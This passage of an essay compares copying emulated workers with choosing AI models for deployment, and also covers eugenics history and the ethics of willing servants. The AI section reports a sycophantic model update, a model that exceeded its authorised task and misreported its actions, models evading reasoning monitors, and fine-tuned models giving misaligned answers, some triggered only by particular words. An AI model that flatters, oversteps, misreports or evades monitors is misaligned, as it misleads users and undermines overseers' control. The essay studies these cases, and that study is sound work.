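A firm that itself bears the cost of uniformity has good reason to pay for variety. Hong and Page note that a person's value to a team depends on how the other members think, so an unusual lawyer may be worth more than a slightly more able one. In the example of valuing a company, consulting a second clan would cut the typical error from about $7.1 million to $5.5 million. By Hanson's figures, the second-best clan is only about 3 percent less productive than the best, so the gain in accuracy would be well worth the lost productivity. The firm could find good combinations by testing mixed teams, much as Muir compared whole cages of hens.

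A market may provide too little variety when the harm comes from many firms making the same choice. Suppose 100 firms each produce $100 million of services a year, and using the best clan instead of the second best adds $3.4 million to each firm's profit. Each clan has an independent 1 percent chance per year of making an error that stops work at every firm using it. A firm that switches to the second-best clan gives up $3.4 million and faces the same risk of a stoppage. But if half the firms switched, the chance of all 100 stopping in the same year would fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Their customers would benefit greatly, but no single firm could provide that protection or charge for it.

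The market might still correct part of the problem. If one firm alone switched to another clan, it would be the only firm still operating when the best clan failed, about once a century. It could then copy its own workers to meet the demand and charge very high prices. Switching would pay if the firm expected to earn at least $340 million extra in such a year. It would not pay if the government capped emergency prices, or if the damage was done before the firm could help.

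Firms also cannot pay to avoid a weakness that nobody has discovered. And because rivals can often imitate an invention, a firm that hires an unusual clan to invent things may bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Firms will therefore hire fewer such workers than would be best for everyone.

### Fewer kinds of life

Suppose variety had no practical value, and there were two worlds, each with 10 billion equally happy workers. In the first, every worker is a different person, while the second has 10 million copies of each of 1,000 originals. Someone who cares only about the amount of happiness has no reason to prefer either world, but many people would think the second had lost something.

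In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people need to see different "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life are good. This reason is partly practical and would weaken as people learned more from the experiments. But Mill also thought that developing one's own character was part of living well. Copies could also develop their own characters, since each would have her own experiences, though all 10 million would start from the same one.

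The size of the loss depends on what counts as a kind of life. One copy of the lawyer might become a plumber and another a judge, and after thirty years they might have little in common except their childhood. If 10 billion ordinary humans went on living beside trillions of emulations, no kind of person would have to disappear, but most kinds would become a tiny share of the population. That change matters more to someone who cares what most lives are like than to someone who wants every kind of person to exist somewhere.

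Branwen's clone world might even contain more extreme people than ours. Some rare talents may depend on a whole combination of genes, which would explain why the children of someone like Napoleon seldom match him. Cloning would preserve the combination that ordinary reproduction breaks up, and so would copying an emulation. But Branwen also expects the variety of products to fall by orders of magnitude, because makers can cut costs by producing more of each item for fewer kinds of customer. Goods would be cheaper, but fewer would suit someone with unusual tastes.

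A market would not fund more kinds of people for their own sake, except perhaps through charity, because people who are never copied cannot bid for hardware. A government could limit how many copies each person may have, but the more originals it required, the more output would fall. At Hanson's spread of productivity, average output per worker would be about 9 percent lower if an economy copied the 10,000 most productive of 10 billion people instead of the top 1,000, and about 28 percent lower if it copied the top million. If clans' errors correlate at 0.1, better judgement is a reason to use perhaps 100 clans, so a government that required a million would have to value variety mostly for other reasons.

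## Eugenics as a precedent, and the ethics of copying willing servants

Governments and private enthusiasts have tried before to decide which kinds of people the world should have more of. They could not copy anyone, so they used marriage, sterilization and sperm banks to influence who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton named this "eugenics" in 1883. Its history shows how people defined merit when they had some power to reward it, and how they treated those they judged to lack it.

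### Galton's marks of worth

*The Possible Improvement of the Human Breed under the existing Conditions* (Galton, 1901) claims that people differ in inborn disposition as much as dogs do. Some dogs are savage and others gentle, and some tire sooner than others. Galton ranked people by "civic worth", which he assumed followed a bell curve. He wanted to help the most worthy marry young and have more children, and thought this mattered more than lowering the birth rate among the least worthy.

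Three years later, Galton (1904) proposed to leave morals out of the discussion as far as possible. He said that character depends on the balance between many qualities, and that education can change that balance. He thought almost everyone could agree on a shorter list of qualities, including health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition.

By 1908 Galton was using three marks of worth (physique, ability and character), and proposed that weakness in any one should outweigh strength in the other two. An employer who sets a minimum for docility before looking at output would apply a similar rule. Galton put physique first partly because it was easy to rate, and character last, though he thought it mattered most. Someone choosing a lawyer to copy would also be tempted to rank output ahead of character, because contracts per day are much easier to count than fairness to colleagues.

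### Sterilisation by law

Galton mostly wanted to encourage births, but American legislators tried to prevent them. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 states eventually had one. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. State officials wanted to sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck, and claimed that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Historians later found that Buck had become pregnant through rape, that her lawyer had barely defended her, and that her daughter had made the school honour roll. Surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under such laws, about a third of them in California.

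The Nazi government passed its own sterilisation law in July 1933, drawing on an American model statute. Special courts of two doctors and a judge could order the sterilisation of people with schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness or "congenital feeble-mindedness", among other conditions. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1939 the regime began to murder disabled people.

These laws did terrible harm but could hardly have changed the population in the way their supporters hoped. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition that appears only in people who inherit a particular gene from both parents. About one in 50 people then carries a single copy and is healthy. If a state sterilised everyone with the condition before they had children, it would take about 41 generations, or 1,000 years, to halve the number of people affected.

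### Eminent men's sperm

The American geneticist H. J. Muller came closer to the idea of copying an elite. In his 1935 book *Out of the Night*, he proposed that women should be free to have children by artificial insemination with the sperm of outstanding men. He thought that within a century or two most people could have the innate quality of men such as Newton, Beethoven, Lenin and Marx. After working in the Soviet Union and leaving disillusioned, he dropped Lenin and Marx from later versions of the list and added Einstein, Descartes and Lincoln.

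Robert Graham, who made a fortune from plastic spectacle lenses, put a version of the plan into practice in California. His sperm bank, the Repository for Germinal Choice, became public in 1980. Graham wanted Nobel laureates as donors, but only the physicist William Shockley, by then notorious for his views on race and intelligence, publicly said he had taken part. Graham turned to younger scientists and other successful men. The bank produced a little over 200 children, none of whom had a laureate as a father, and closed in 1999, two years after Graham's death.

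A sperm donor's child inherits half of his genes but not his education. If genes account for half the variation in a trait, as assumed earlier for clones, the children of an average mother and a donor three standard deviations above average would average only 0.75 standard deviations above, half as far above average as the donor's clones.

By 2026 parents using in vitro fertilisation could also choose among embryos by genetic scores, which American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight sell for disease risks and traits such as height and intelligence. In 2019 the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though companies have advertised larger gains. The adult with the highest IQ in a random group of ten would average about 23 points above the mean, and someone choosing whom to copy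 can test adults directly.

### How copying compares

| | Compulsory sterilisation | Sperm banks and embryo selection | Copying workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The state forces people it rejects | Parents choose | Volunteers may agree, but their copies may be unable to leave |
| Who defines merit | Legislators, doctors and judges | Founders of sperm banks, companies and parents | Whoever pays for the hardware |
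| Effect on the unchosen | They lose the chance to have children | Little direct harm | They keep their lives but may lose their jobs |
| Speed | Centuries | Generations | Days |
| Reversibility | Usually none for the person | The children grow up and make their own choices | Employers can switch to another template, but the existing copies remain |

Eugenic laws did the most harm to people the state rejected. With copying, the people employers choose may be in more danger, because an owner who values a worker has a reason to keep her from leaving. People who were not chosen would also suffer if, as Hanson expects, wages fell too low for most ordinary people to live on, but the harm would come from competition rather than forced sterilization.

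Fast copying makes a mistaken idea of merit more dangerous. Muller's first list had led to no children of Lenin's by the time Muller changed his mind about him. If Muller had been able to copy Lenin in 1935, there might have been a million Lenins by then. An economy could switch from one person's scan to others within a day, but somebody would still have to support the copies already running or end their lives.

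### Choice without force

Some philosophers defend genetic selection when parents choose. In a 2001 article, Julian Savulescu argued that parents should pick, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Nicholas Agar, in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), argued that a state should let parents follow their own ideas of a good life instead of imposing one, but that parents should not narrow the range of lives their child could choose.

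Neither defence applies easily to copying workers. Savulescu asks parents to choose for the child's sake, but an employer picks the lawyer whose work is worth the most to him. If her copy also has a good life, that may be because happy lawyers work better. Agar's limit is easier to apply, because a copy begins with every skill and interest the template had. But the copy may have less freedom to use them, for example if nobody will pay for her to learn the violin.

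Robert Sparrow replied to Savulescu and others in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011). He argued that if parents should choose the child who will have the best life, then parents in a prejudiced society should choose the kind of child the prejudice favours. Many parents, each acting freely, could then produce the uniform population that the old eugenicists wanted. Michael Sandel made a related point in *The Case Against Perfection* by comparing Graham's bank with a commercial one. The commercial bank looked for tall, college-educated donors because customers asked for them, and one of its founders said it would supply high-school dropouts if customers wanted them. Sandel doubted that leaving the choice to a market made a moral difference.

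This reply applies more strongly to copying. Most parents want a child of their own more than they want the best possible child, so their choices still produce a great variety of people. Employers have no such attachment, and thousands of firms could choose to copy the same few slightly more productive people without anyone planning it.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

Even if employers chose freely and treated everyone well, it might be wrong to fill the world with people who want to serve. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defended making artificial people who want to serve, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. Petersen developed the defence in *Designing People to Serve* by imagining a machine that can make a person to almost any specification, out of flesh or metal.

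He begins with a button that makes an ordinary baby, which he finds no worse than in vitro fertilisation. Another button makes someone who dislikes tobacco or loves mathematics, tastes that parents already try to encourage. Further buttons make people who love helping others or who take great joy in clean laundry. At each step he looks for a principled reason to object to the new button but not to the earlier ones, and finds none.

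The most obvious objection would be that the machine's designer takes away the new person's freedom. Petersen answers by supposing that evolution, over hundreds of millions of years, has produced humans who love art and science far more than we do. They would be as free as we are. The machine could then build an exact duplicate of one of them. If the duplicate is not free, freedom must depend on how a person came into existence, since the two differ in no other way.

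Emulation would come close to making this thought experiment real, except that nobody designed the lawyer's love of contracts, which helps Petersen's case. She acquired it at university or in her first job, before anyone thought of copying her, and her copies love contracts because she does.

Petersen attaches conditions to his defence. He holds that nobody may create people who will be miserable or who crave work that endangers them, and that it would be wrong to make servants go on serving if they come to want something else. If there were suddenly no laundry to do, he says, we would owe the launderers some unnecessarily dirty clothes. By the same reasoning, an employer who had made 4,000 copies of a lawyer who loves drafting leases would owe them leases to draft even after demand had gone, at a cost of $200,000 a day if each copy costs $50 a day.

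He also considers whether willing servants would teach people to expect everyone else to serve willingly. He thinks education could prevent this, since nobody assumes that all people like haggis just because some do. The experiments described earlier give less reason for confidence, because people more readily assumed that a worker loved her job when she was badly treated.

Petersen admits he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about his own conclusion. He gives the feeling little weight because gut reactions to people who seem different have often been wrong. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, replies that instinctive sympathy has also contributed to moral progress. Both are right about the history, so the feeling is a reason to look for a better argument but a weak argument by itself.

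### Love of the work and deference to the boss

In *Servility and self-respect* (Hill 1991, first published in 1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill suspected that servility could be as much a vice as arrogance, and asked how that could be so when servile people may sacrifice only their own interests. His best-known example is a wife who is happy and proud to serve her husband. She wears what he likes, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill 2012) describes one way of lacking self-respect as failing to appreciate one's equal rights, either by being unaware of them or by valuing them too little.

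If nobody threatens a deferential wife, it is hard to say why she lacks freedom. Garnett points out in *Ghost-Written Lives* that her deference may be part of her deepest self. If freedom means living by one's own deepest values, she may be completely free. A critic could say that she is unfree because her values are wrong, but would then have to explain why wrong values are a failure of self-government rather than some other kind of failure.

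Garnett locates the problem in the deferential wife's relationship with her husband. A deferential person treats someone else's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever those wishes are. Even if she chooses this life freely, it is less fully her own because another person rules her.

If Garnett is right, the objection to copying a deferential template holds even if she was deferential before anyone chose her. A lawyer who has obeyed every boss since she was 22 did not get her deference from the employer who copies her, but a million copies of her would still live by other people's wishes. The employer would be responsible for making her lack of independence so common.

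*Designing AI with Rights* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes an imaginary butler, Robo-Jeeves, who adopts all of his owner's wishes as his own. If the owner died, Robo-Jeeves would have to reorganise everything he wanted, whereas the owner would need no such change if he lost the butler. A lawyer who loves contracts is in a different position, because her reasons for working come from the work itself. If her firm closed, she would presumably look for another with interesting contracts.

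Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, gives a real example of contented work without servility. Cam, a custodian at the University of California, Riverside, has cleaned the student cafeteria since he graduated there in the 1980s and has never sought promotion. He likes being part of a university, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A worker like Cam would quit if conditions became bad enough, and he would not give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. Copying a person like him would not multiply servility, whereas copying Caplan's humble servant, who never complains, probably would.

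Accepting deletion is harder to judge. Schwitzgebel thinks a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but would be making a mistake if he died to save the child's left hand. He and Garza would also object to creating a human-like mind that cheerfully destroyed itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. Hanson's plumber makes 1,000 copies of himself each morning, and nearly all of them end after two hours of fixing taps. His employer profits whether or not he is right to accept this. If he survives in the copy that goes on, as he believes, the others lose little more than the memory of two hours' work, but if he doesn't, each of them gives up decades of life for a small repair.

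### Where the desire came from

Schwitzgebel and Garza think the origin of a desire matters as well as its content. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wakes with a passion for diving into the Sun to study it, and dives in at once. Second Probe has nearly the same mind but grew up with robot parents, went to school, considered other careers and gradually settled on the same mission. They conclude that Second Probe's choice is more its own. They therefore propose that anyone who makes a mind with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should give it time to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

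A copied lawyer has much more in common with Second Probe. The childhood she remembers was real, though it was her template's, and it shaped her values. But when the template chose the law, she was thinking about one career in one body, and she never had to ask whether she wanted to be one of 4,000 people drafting the same lease. A copy who will work for thirty years should have time to consider that question, but there cannot be much time for it if she runs for only two hours.

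Bales argues that making willing servants impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. He limits the argument to "mere servants", who have no desires unconnected with serving, so that everything they want depends on what somebody else wants. A lawyer who misses her husband and wants to paint is not a mere servant. Bales makes a similar point about Labradors, which were bred to fetch but also want many other things. The more an employer selects people with the "minimal personal life" that Caplan describes, the more closely the workers resemble mere servants.

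He also objects to how servants come to have their desires. In a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is thriving in a more relaxed way, until their dean hypnotises Beth to make her just like Ann. The two now have the same drive, but only Ann's is her own. An employer who gives a copy of Beth simulated stimulants until she works like Ann has done what the dean did, while an employer who copies Ann has done nothing like this to her.

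Bales would still object if a person has her desires because they serve her creator. Whether that is true of a copy depends on what needs explaining. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that if a school admits only children who can read, its rule explains why the class is full of readers but not how any one child learned to read. Similarly, an employer's choice explains why there are so many lawyers who love leases, but the template's life explains why each copy loves them.

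Repeated selection blurs the distinction between choosing a devoted mind and designing one. Suppose an employer trains 1,000 copies of a lawyer, keeps the most devoted one and copies her for the next round. After 50 rounds, he may have a lawyer more devoted to the firm than the human original was. He never altered her mind directly, but he selected for his own interests in every round, so the objection to designing willing servants still largely applies.

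In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) lists another objection, which he has made himself, that people who program servants are being manipulative. Someone who copies an adult does not need to program her desires, but he might still steer her without her knowledge by starting every copy from the morning when she was most eager to please, or by letting her believe that she is still in her old office.

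Chomanski nevertheless argues that criminal law should generally permit making willing servants, perhaps excepting extremely servile ones. He compares two professors who want a student to follow them into philosophy. One gives her misleading career advice, and the other slips a mind-control pill into her water. The pill is worse because it overrides a mind that developed independently of the professor. He says programmers cannot do this to a new artificial person, who has no earlier values to override. An emulation, however, has a lifetime of earlier values, so altering her to make her more willing is closer to using the pill, and Chomanski's case for leniency does not cover it.

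### Whether the copy could have had a better life

A defender of copying can argue that it leaves no one worse off. Petersen argues that making a person to do laundry does not harm that person, because making a sculptor instead would have created someone else. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Someone could still object that the world would be better with the sculptor, but Petersen sees nothing wrong with making both. If adding a good but imperfect life were wrong, he says, we should also stop most animals and many people from reproducing.

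Bales argues that an act can be wrong even if it leaves no one worse off. He cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who conceive a child only in order to sell it into slavery. Even if the child would rather be a slave than never exist, the couple have acted wrongly. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and then kill it painlessly at age nine. Few people would accept the excuse that the child would otherwise never have lived.

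Copying further weakens the excuse. The nonidentity argument may justify an employer's decision to copy the lawyer instead of a sculptor, but not his decision to start her file in a windowless office with no holidays. He could have started the same file, with the same memories and hopes, on better terms, so the copy can reasonably say that this better life could have been hers.

### Whether the original can consent for her copies

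If the lawyer signs a contract committing each of her copies to ten years of work, every copy will remember signing it and will at first have the same reasons for keeping the promise. This makes her consent worth much more than a parent's consent on behalf of a child, since the parent may know nothing about what the child will want.

But even a promise that binds only the person who made it has limits. Courts in many countries will not force an employee to keep working, though they may make her pay for breaking a contract. Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery. If the lawyer cannot give up her own right to leave, she cannot give up her copies' right either. The most she could plausibly pass on to a copy is a debt, such as the cost of its hardware.

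Who profits also matters. If the scan destroys the lawyer's brain, everyone who remembers signing the contract will have to live with it. If later scans leave the original alive, she could collect a fee and go home while her copies did the work. Her interests would then conflict with theirs, and her signature would deserve less weight. The plumber's case falls between these two. If he thinks he is equally likely to wake as any of the 1,000 copies, he accepts a 999 in 1,000 chance of ending after one job. If he feels sure that he will be the one who goes home, he is accepting that ending on behalf of other people.

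Asking each copy when she wakes whether she still accepts the contract would help, but her agreement would be weaker evidence of fair terms than it seems. An employer who copies someone willing to accept a contract will have a workforce that accepts it unanimously, even if 999 people in 1,000 would refuse. A regulator would learn more about fairness by asking people who weren't selected for their willingness to accept the terms.

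A copy who refuses a job also needs a way to go on living. Running her for a two-hour job costs about $4, while running her for thirty more years would cost about $550,000. If one copy in 1,000 refused and the employer had to pay for those thirty years, refusals would add about $550 to the average cost of a $4 job. Storing her file would be far cheaper, but it would not give her the life she had asked for. A strong right to refuse would therefore give employers even more reason to look for people whose copies never refuse.

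## How choosing AI models for deployment compares

Nobody can copy a human mind yet, but AI companies already choose one language model and run many copies of it. A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on vast amounts of text, and its learning is stored in a file of numbers called weights. A developer trains several versions, compares them, releases one and runs as many copies as users need. In spring 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a single default personality had to suit them all. Every copy has the habits of the released version, just as emulated workers would share the habits of the person they were copied from.

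### Who does the choosing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains and picks new versions of ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on good answers written by people or by other models. They then score the model's own answers with "reward signals" and train it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one candidate.

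The candidate then goes through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, and informal trials by experienced staff. Finally, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at how they rate it, which of two answers they choose, and how they use it.

Business customers choose among models that developers have already released. A law firm, for example, can run several models on last year's contracts and compare their mistakes and prices. Some developers also let customers modify a released model by training it further on their own examples.

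In most of the emulation debate, whoever pays for the hardware chooses which minds to copy. ChatGPT's 500 million users have a more direct influence, because their ratings can be used to train the next version. Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses because flatterers get ahead today. Users who rate answers are in a similar position to those bosses, since they can reward flattery with high ratings.

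### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

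The candidate model did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it. By Sunday, April 27, staff saw the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to treat personality faults as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

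A small trial can also miss rare harms. Suppose flattery seriously hurt one user in 100,000 each week. A week's trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance of including no cases, but among 500 million users there would be 5,000 that week. An employer who tried out a few dozen copies of a lawyer before making a million would face the same problem.

Flattery differs from docility, since a flatterer may praise a bad plan without carrying out anyone's orders. But the episode raises the question of whether a docile worker obeys its owner or its customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had a whole section against such behaviour. The update therefore pleased users with behaviour that OpenAI prohibited. An emulated lawyer rented out to clients might do the same if her clan made more copies of whichever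 version the clients rated highest.

Repeated selection could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer picks the best liked of ten candidates, and being liked correlates with flattery at 0.3 (an invented figure). The winner would typically be about 0.46 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If each round started from the last winner and the candidates varied as much as before, five rounds would add about 2.3 standard deviations, even if nobody intended to select for flattery.

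Later measurements suggest that flattery was not limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave eleven leading models accounts of things users had done. The models endorsed the users' conduct about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the accounts mentioned deception or manipulation. Participants in the paper's experiments rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. User choice will therefore tend to favour flattery unless the developer selects against it.

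### A candidate rejected for its conduct

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a model with the opposite fault, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had designed to do more complex tasks without human help. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on how it told users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

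GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the brilliant lawyer who rewrites the firm's standard clauses without asking, except that the model also misreports its changes. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month, is evidence that diligence and docility need not conflict. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as more capable than its predecessor in cybersecurity and better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

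This simulation is close to Shulman's proposal for emulations, in which fresh copies of one saved state face thousands of trials. It also has the same limit as his method. A model with no failures in 54,000 independent trials could still fail about once in 18,000 tasks. If its copies did ten million tasks a day, they could fail more than 500 times daily.

Shulman also hoped to inspect a worker's software directly. Developers can read every number in an AI model's file, but that has not made its motives easy to check. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and they use other programs to monitor it. But OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade such monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to.

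### Training one trait and changing another

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when a developer makes a model friendlier. They took real conversations between people and models and rewrote the models' answers in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers and asked them factual and medical questions, including some that tested whether the models would repeat common falsehoods or conspiracy theories.

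| Change in the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user states a false belief | 11 |
| The user states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task, so an extra seven points is a large increase. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style had effects ranging from a 3-point rise in error rates to a 13-point fall, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors. Nearly all the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who chose between candidates on those tests alone would have missed the problem.

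Agreeable people perform slightly better than others at work, so someone judging by human workers would not have predicted this result. But the comparison is loose because the experiment changed how a model writes. Text in a comforting style may contradict people less often than other text, even though a kind doctor can tell a sad patient that he is wrong.

Trainers may be able to break the link. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found little change in how often models refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang then made the users' messages in the training conversations disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming answers. They report that this reduced the vulnerability across four models. Unlike an employer who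 wants a lawyer both warm and blunt and has to find one, a developer can change the examples and train again.

Training a model on a narrow task can have side effects far outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give vicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 trained the same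 way.

In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picked up the apparent intention behind the code, as though it had learned to be an assistant that would secretly sabotage a customer. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Ordinary training for a narrow job may be safe, but a firm that unknowingly trained a model on its own files full of dishonest advice could change much more than the model's legal drafting.

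The damage can also be hard to find. Some of the models misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, so they would have passed a test that never used it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, helped to predict how badly it would answer each of them afterwards. Breeders can make similar predictions from genetic correlations, using a tested formula that developers lack.

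These findings are most relevant to Shulman's proposal to alter emulations by trial and error. They have little relevance to copying an unaltered person, whose faults are already present for a tester to find.

### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Customers can choose among hundreds of models, but they get less variety than they might expect from that number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

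| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

If the models either shared a mistake or guessed at random, these rates would mean that they shared about 40 percent of their mistakes in the first set and 34 percent in the second. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A customer who uses the best two models to get a second opinion may therefore get less independent answers than one who accepts a weaker second model. Some of the agreement probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would fool people too.

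Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, which is a good reason for rankings to agree, but a model's quirks would also affect an applicant at every firm that used that model.

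The evidence on creative work is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

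Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to one question will always score as similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that score two or three times as often, so part of the effect remains. The metaphor example was also unusually uniform, since time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent compared it to a river.

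Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study never measured how varied people's answers would be. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare the two and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Today's models are therefore probably less varied than people, though by less than it first appeared.

The remedy may be easy, because Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the instructions. Less common metaphors already appeared unprompted, so the instructions only had to make them more frequent. Copies of one lawyer might also produce a wider range of ideas if each were told to avoid the obvious one.

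### Whether models like the work

Developers have begun to test which tasks models prefer. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described experiments in which the model chose between tasks, or between a task and opting out. The model ranked more than 90 percent of the helpful or harmless tasks above opting out and avoided harmful ones. That August, Anthropic let the model end conversations with persistently abusive users, in case such conversations were bad for the model.

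An AI model's choice of tasks is weak evidence that it enjoys anything. Training rewards helpful answers, so a model will tend to choose helpful tasks whether or not it has feelings. If a copied lawyer drafts contracts in a free week, that is better evidence of enjoyment, because she had a life in which she could have come to hate the work, and we know from other people what enjoyment is like. A model has a free week only if somebody sets one up, and its training also shapes what it does then.

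Love of work has less commercial value in a model, because the employer has no wages to save. The persistence that employers hope to get from enthusiasts still matters, and OpenAI's concern with "laziness" suggests that developers select for it directly. A worker who is less inclined to stop may also be less inclined to ask permission, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Trained, owned and easy to replace

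Hanson's account of falling wages does not apply to AI models, because a model does not agree to be copied and has no standard of living to give up. His main safeguard against slavery, the need for volunteers, is also missing, since nobody needs a model's consent to create it.

Caplan's premises fit AI models better. Developers own their models and face few legal limits on how they treat them. They also train models to follow directions, which makes the models more like the designed servants Petersen defends than like copied people. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI treated both pleasing users too much and exceeding instructions as faults. An owner who is responsible for what a worker does to other people has reason to want it to have some judgement, and Caplan's humble servant may have too little.

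The arithmetic of searching 10 billion people does not apply to AI models either, because training can produce a combination of traits that no earlier model had. Each new version often builds on the last, so developing models is more like breeding foxes than copying lawyers, and side effects can build up in the same way. The evidence on testing and shared errors is therefore a better guide to how a copied workforce would behave than the evidence on warmth or insecure code.

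AI models avoid most of the slow drift that might spoil a lawyer over thirty years. Using a model does not normally change its weights, so each new conversation starts from the same state, like the plumber's copies each morning. Features that let a model keep notes on a user bring back some of the problem. OpenAI found that these notes made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was common.

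A bad choice of AI model is also easier to undo. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o within days and, unlike an employer replacing copied lawyers, had no discarded workers to support. If models turn out to have interests of their own, withdrawing one may create some of the same obligations. Partly for that reason, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists.

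Developers can withdraw a model only while they control the copies. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the downloaded copies. An emulation's file would pose the same problem once a buyer or a thief had it.
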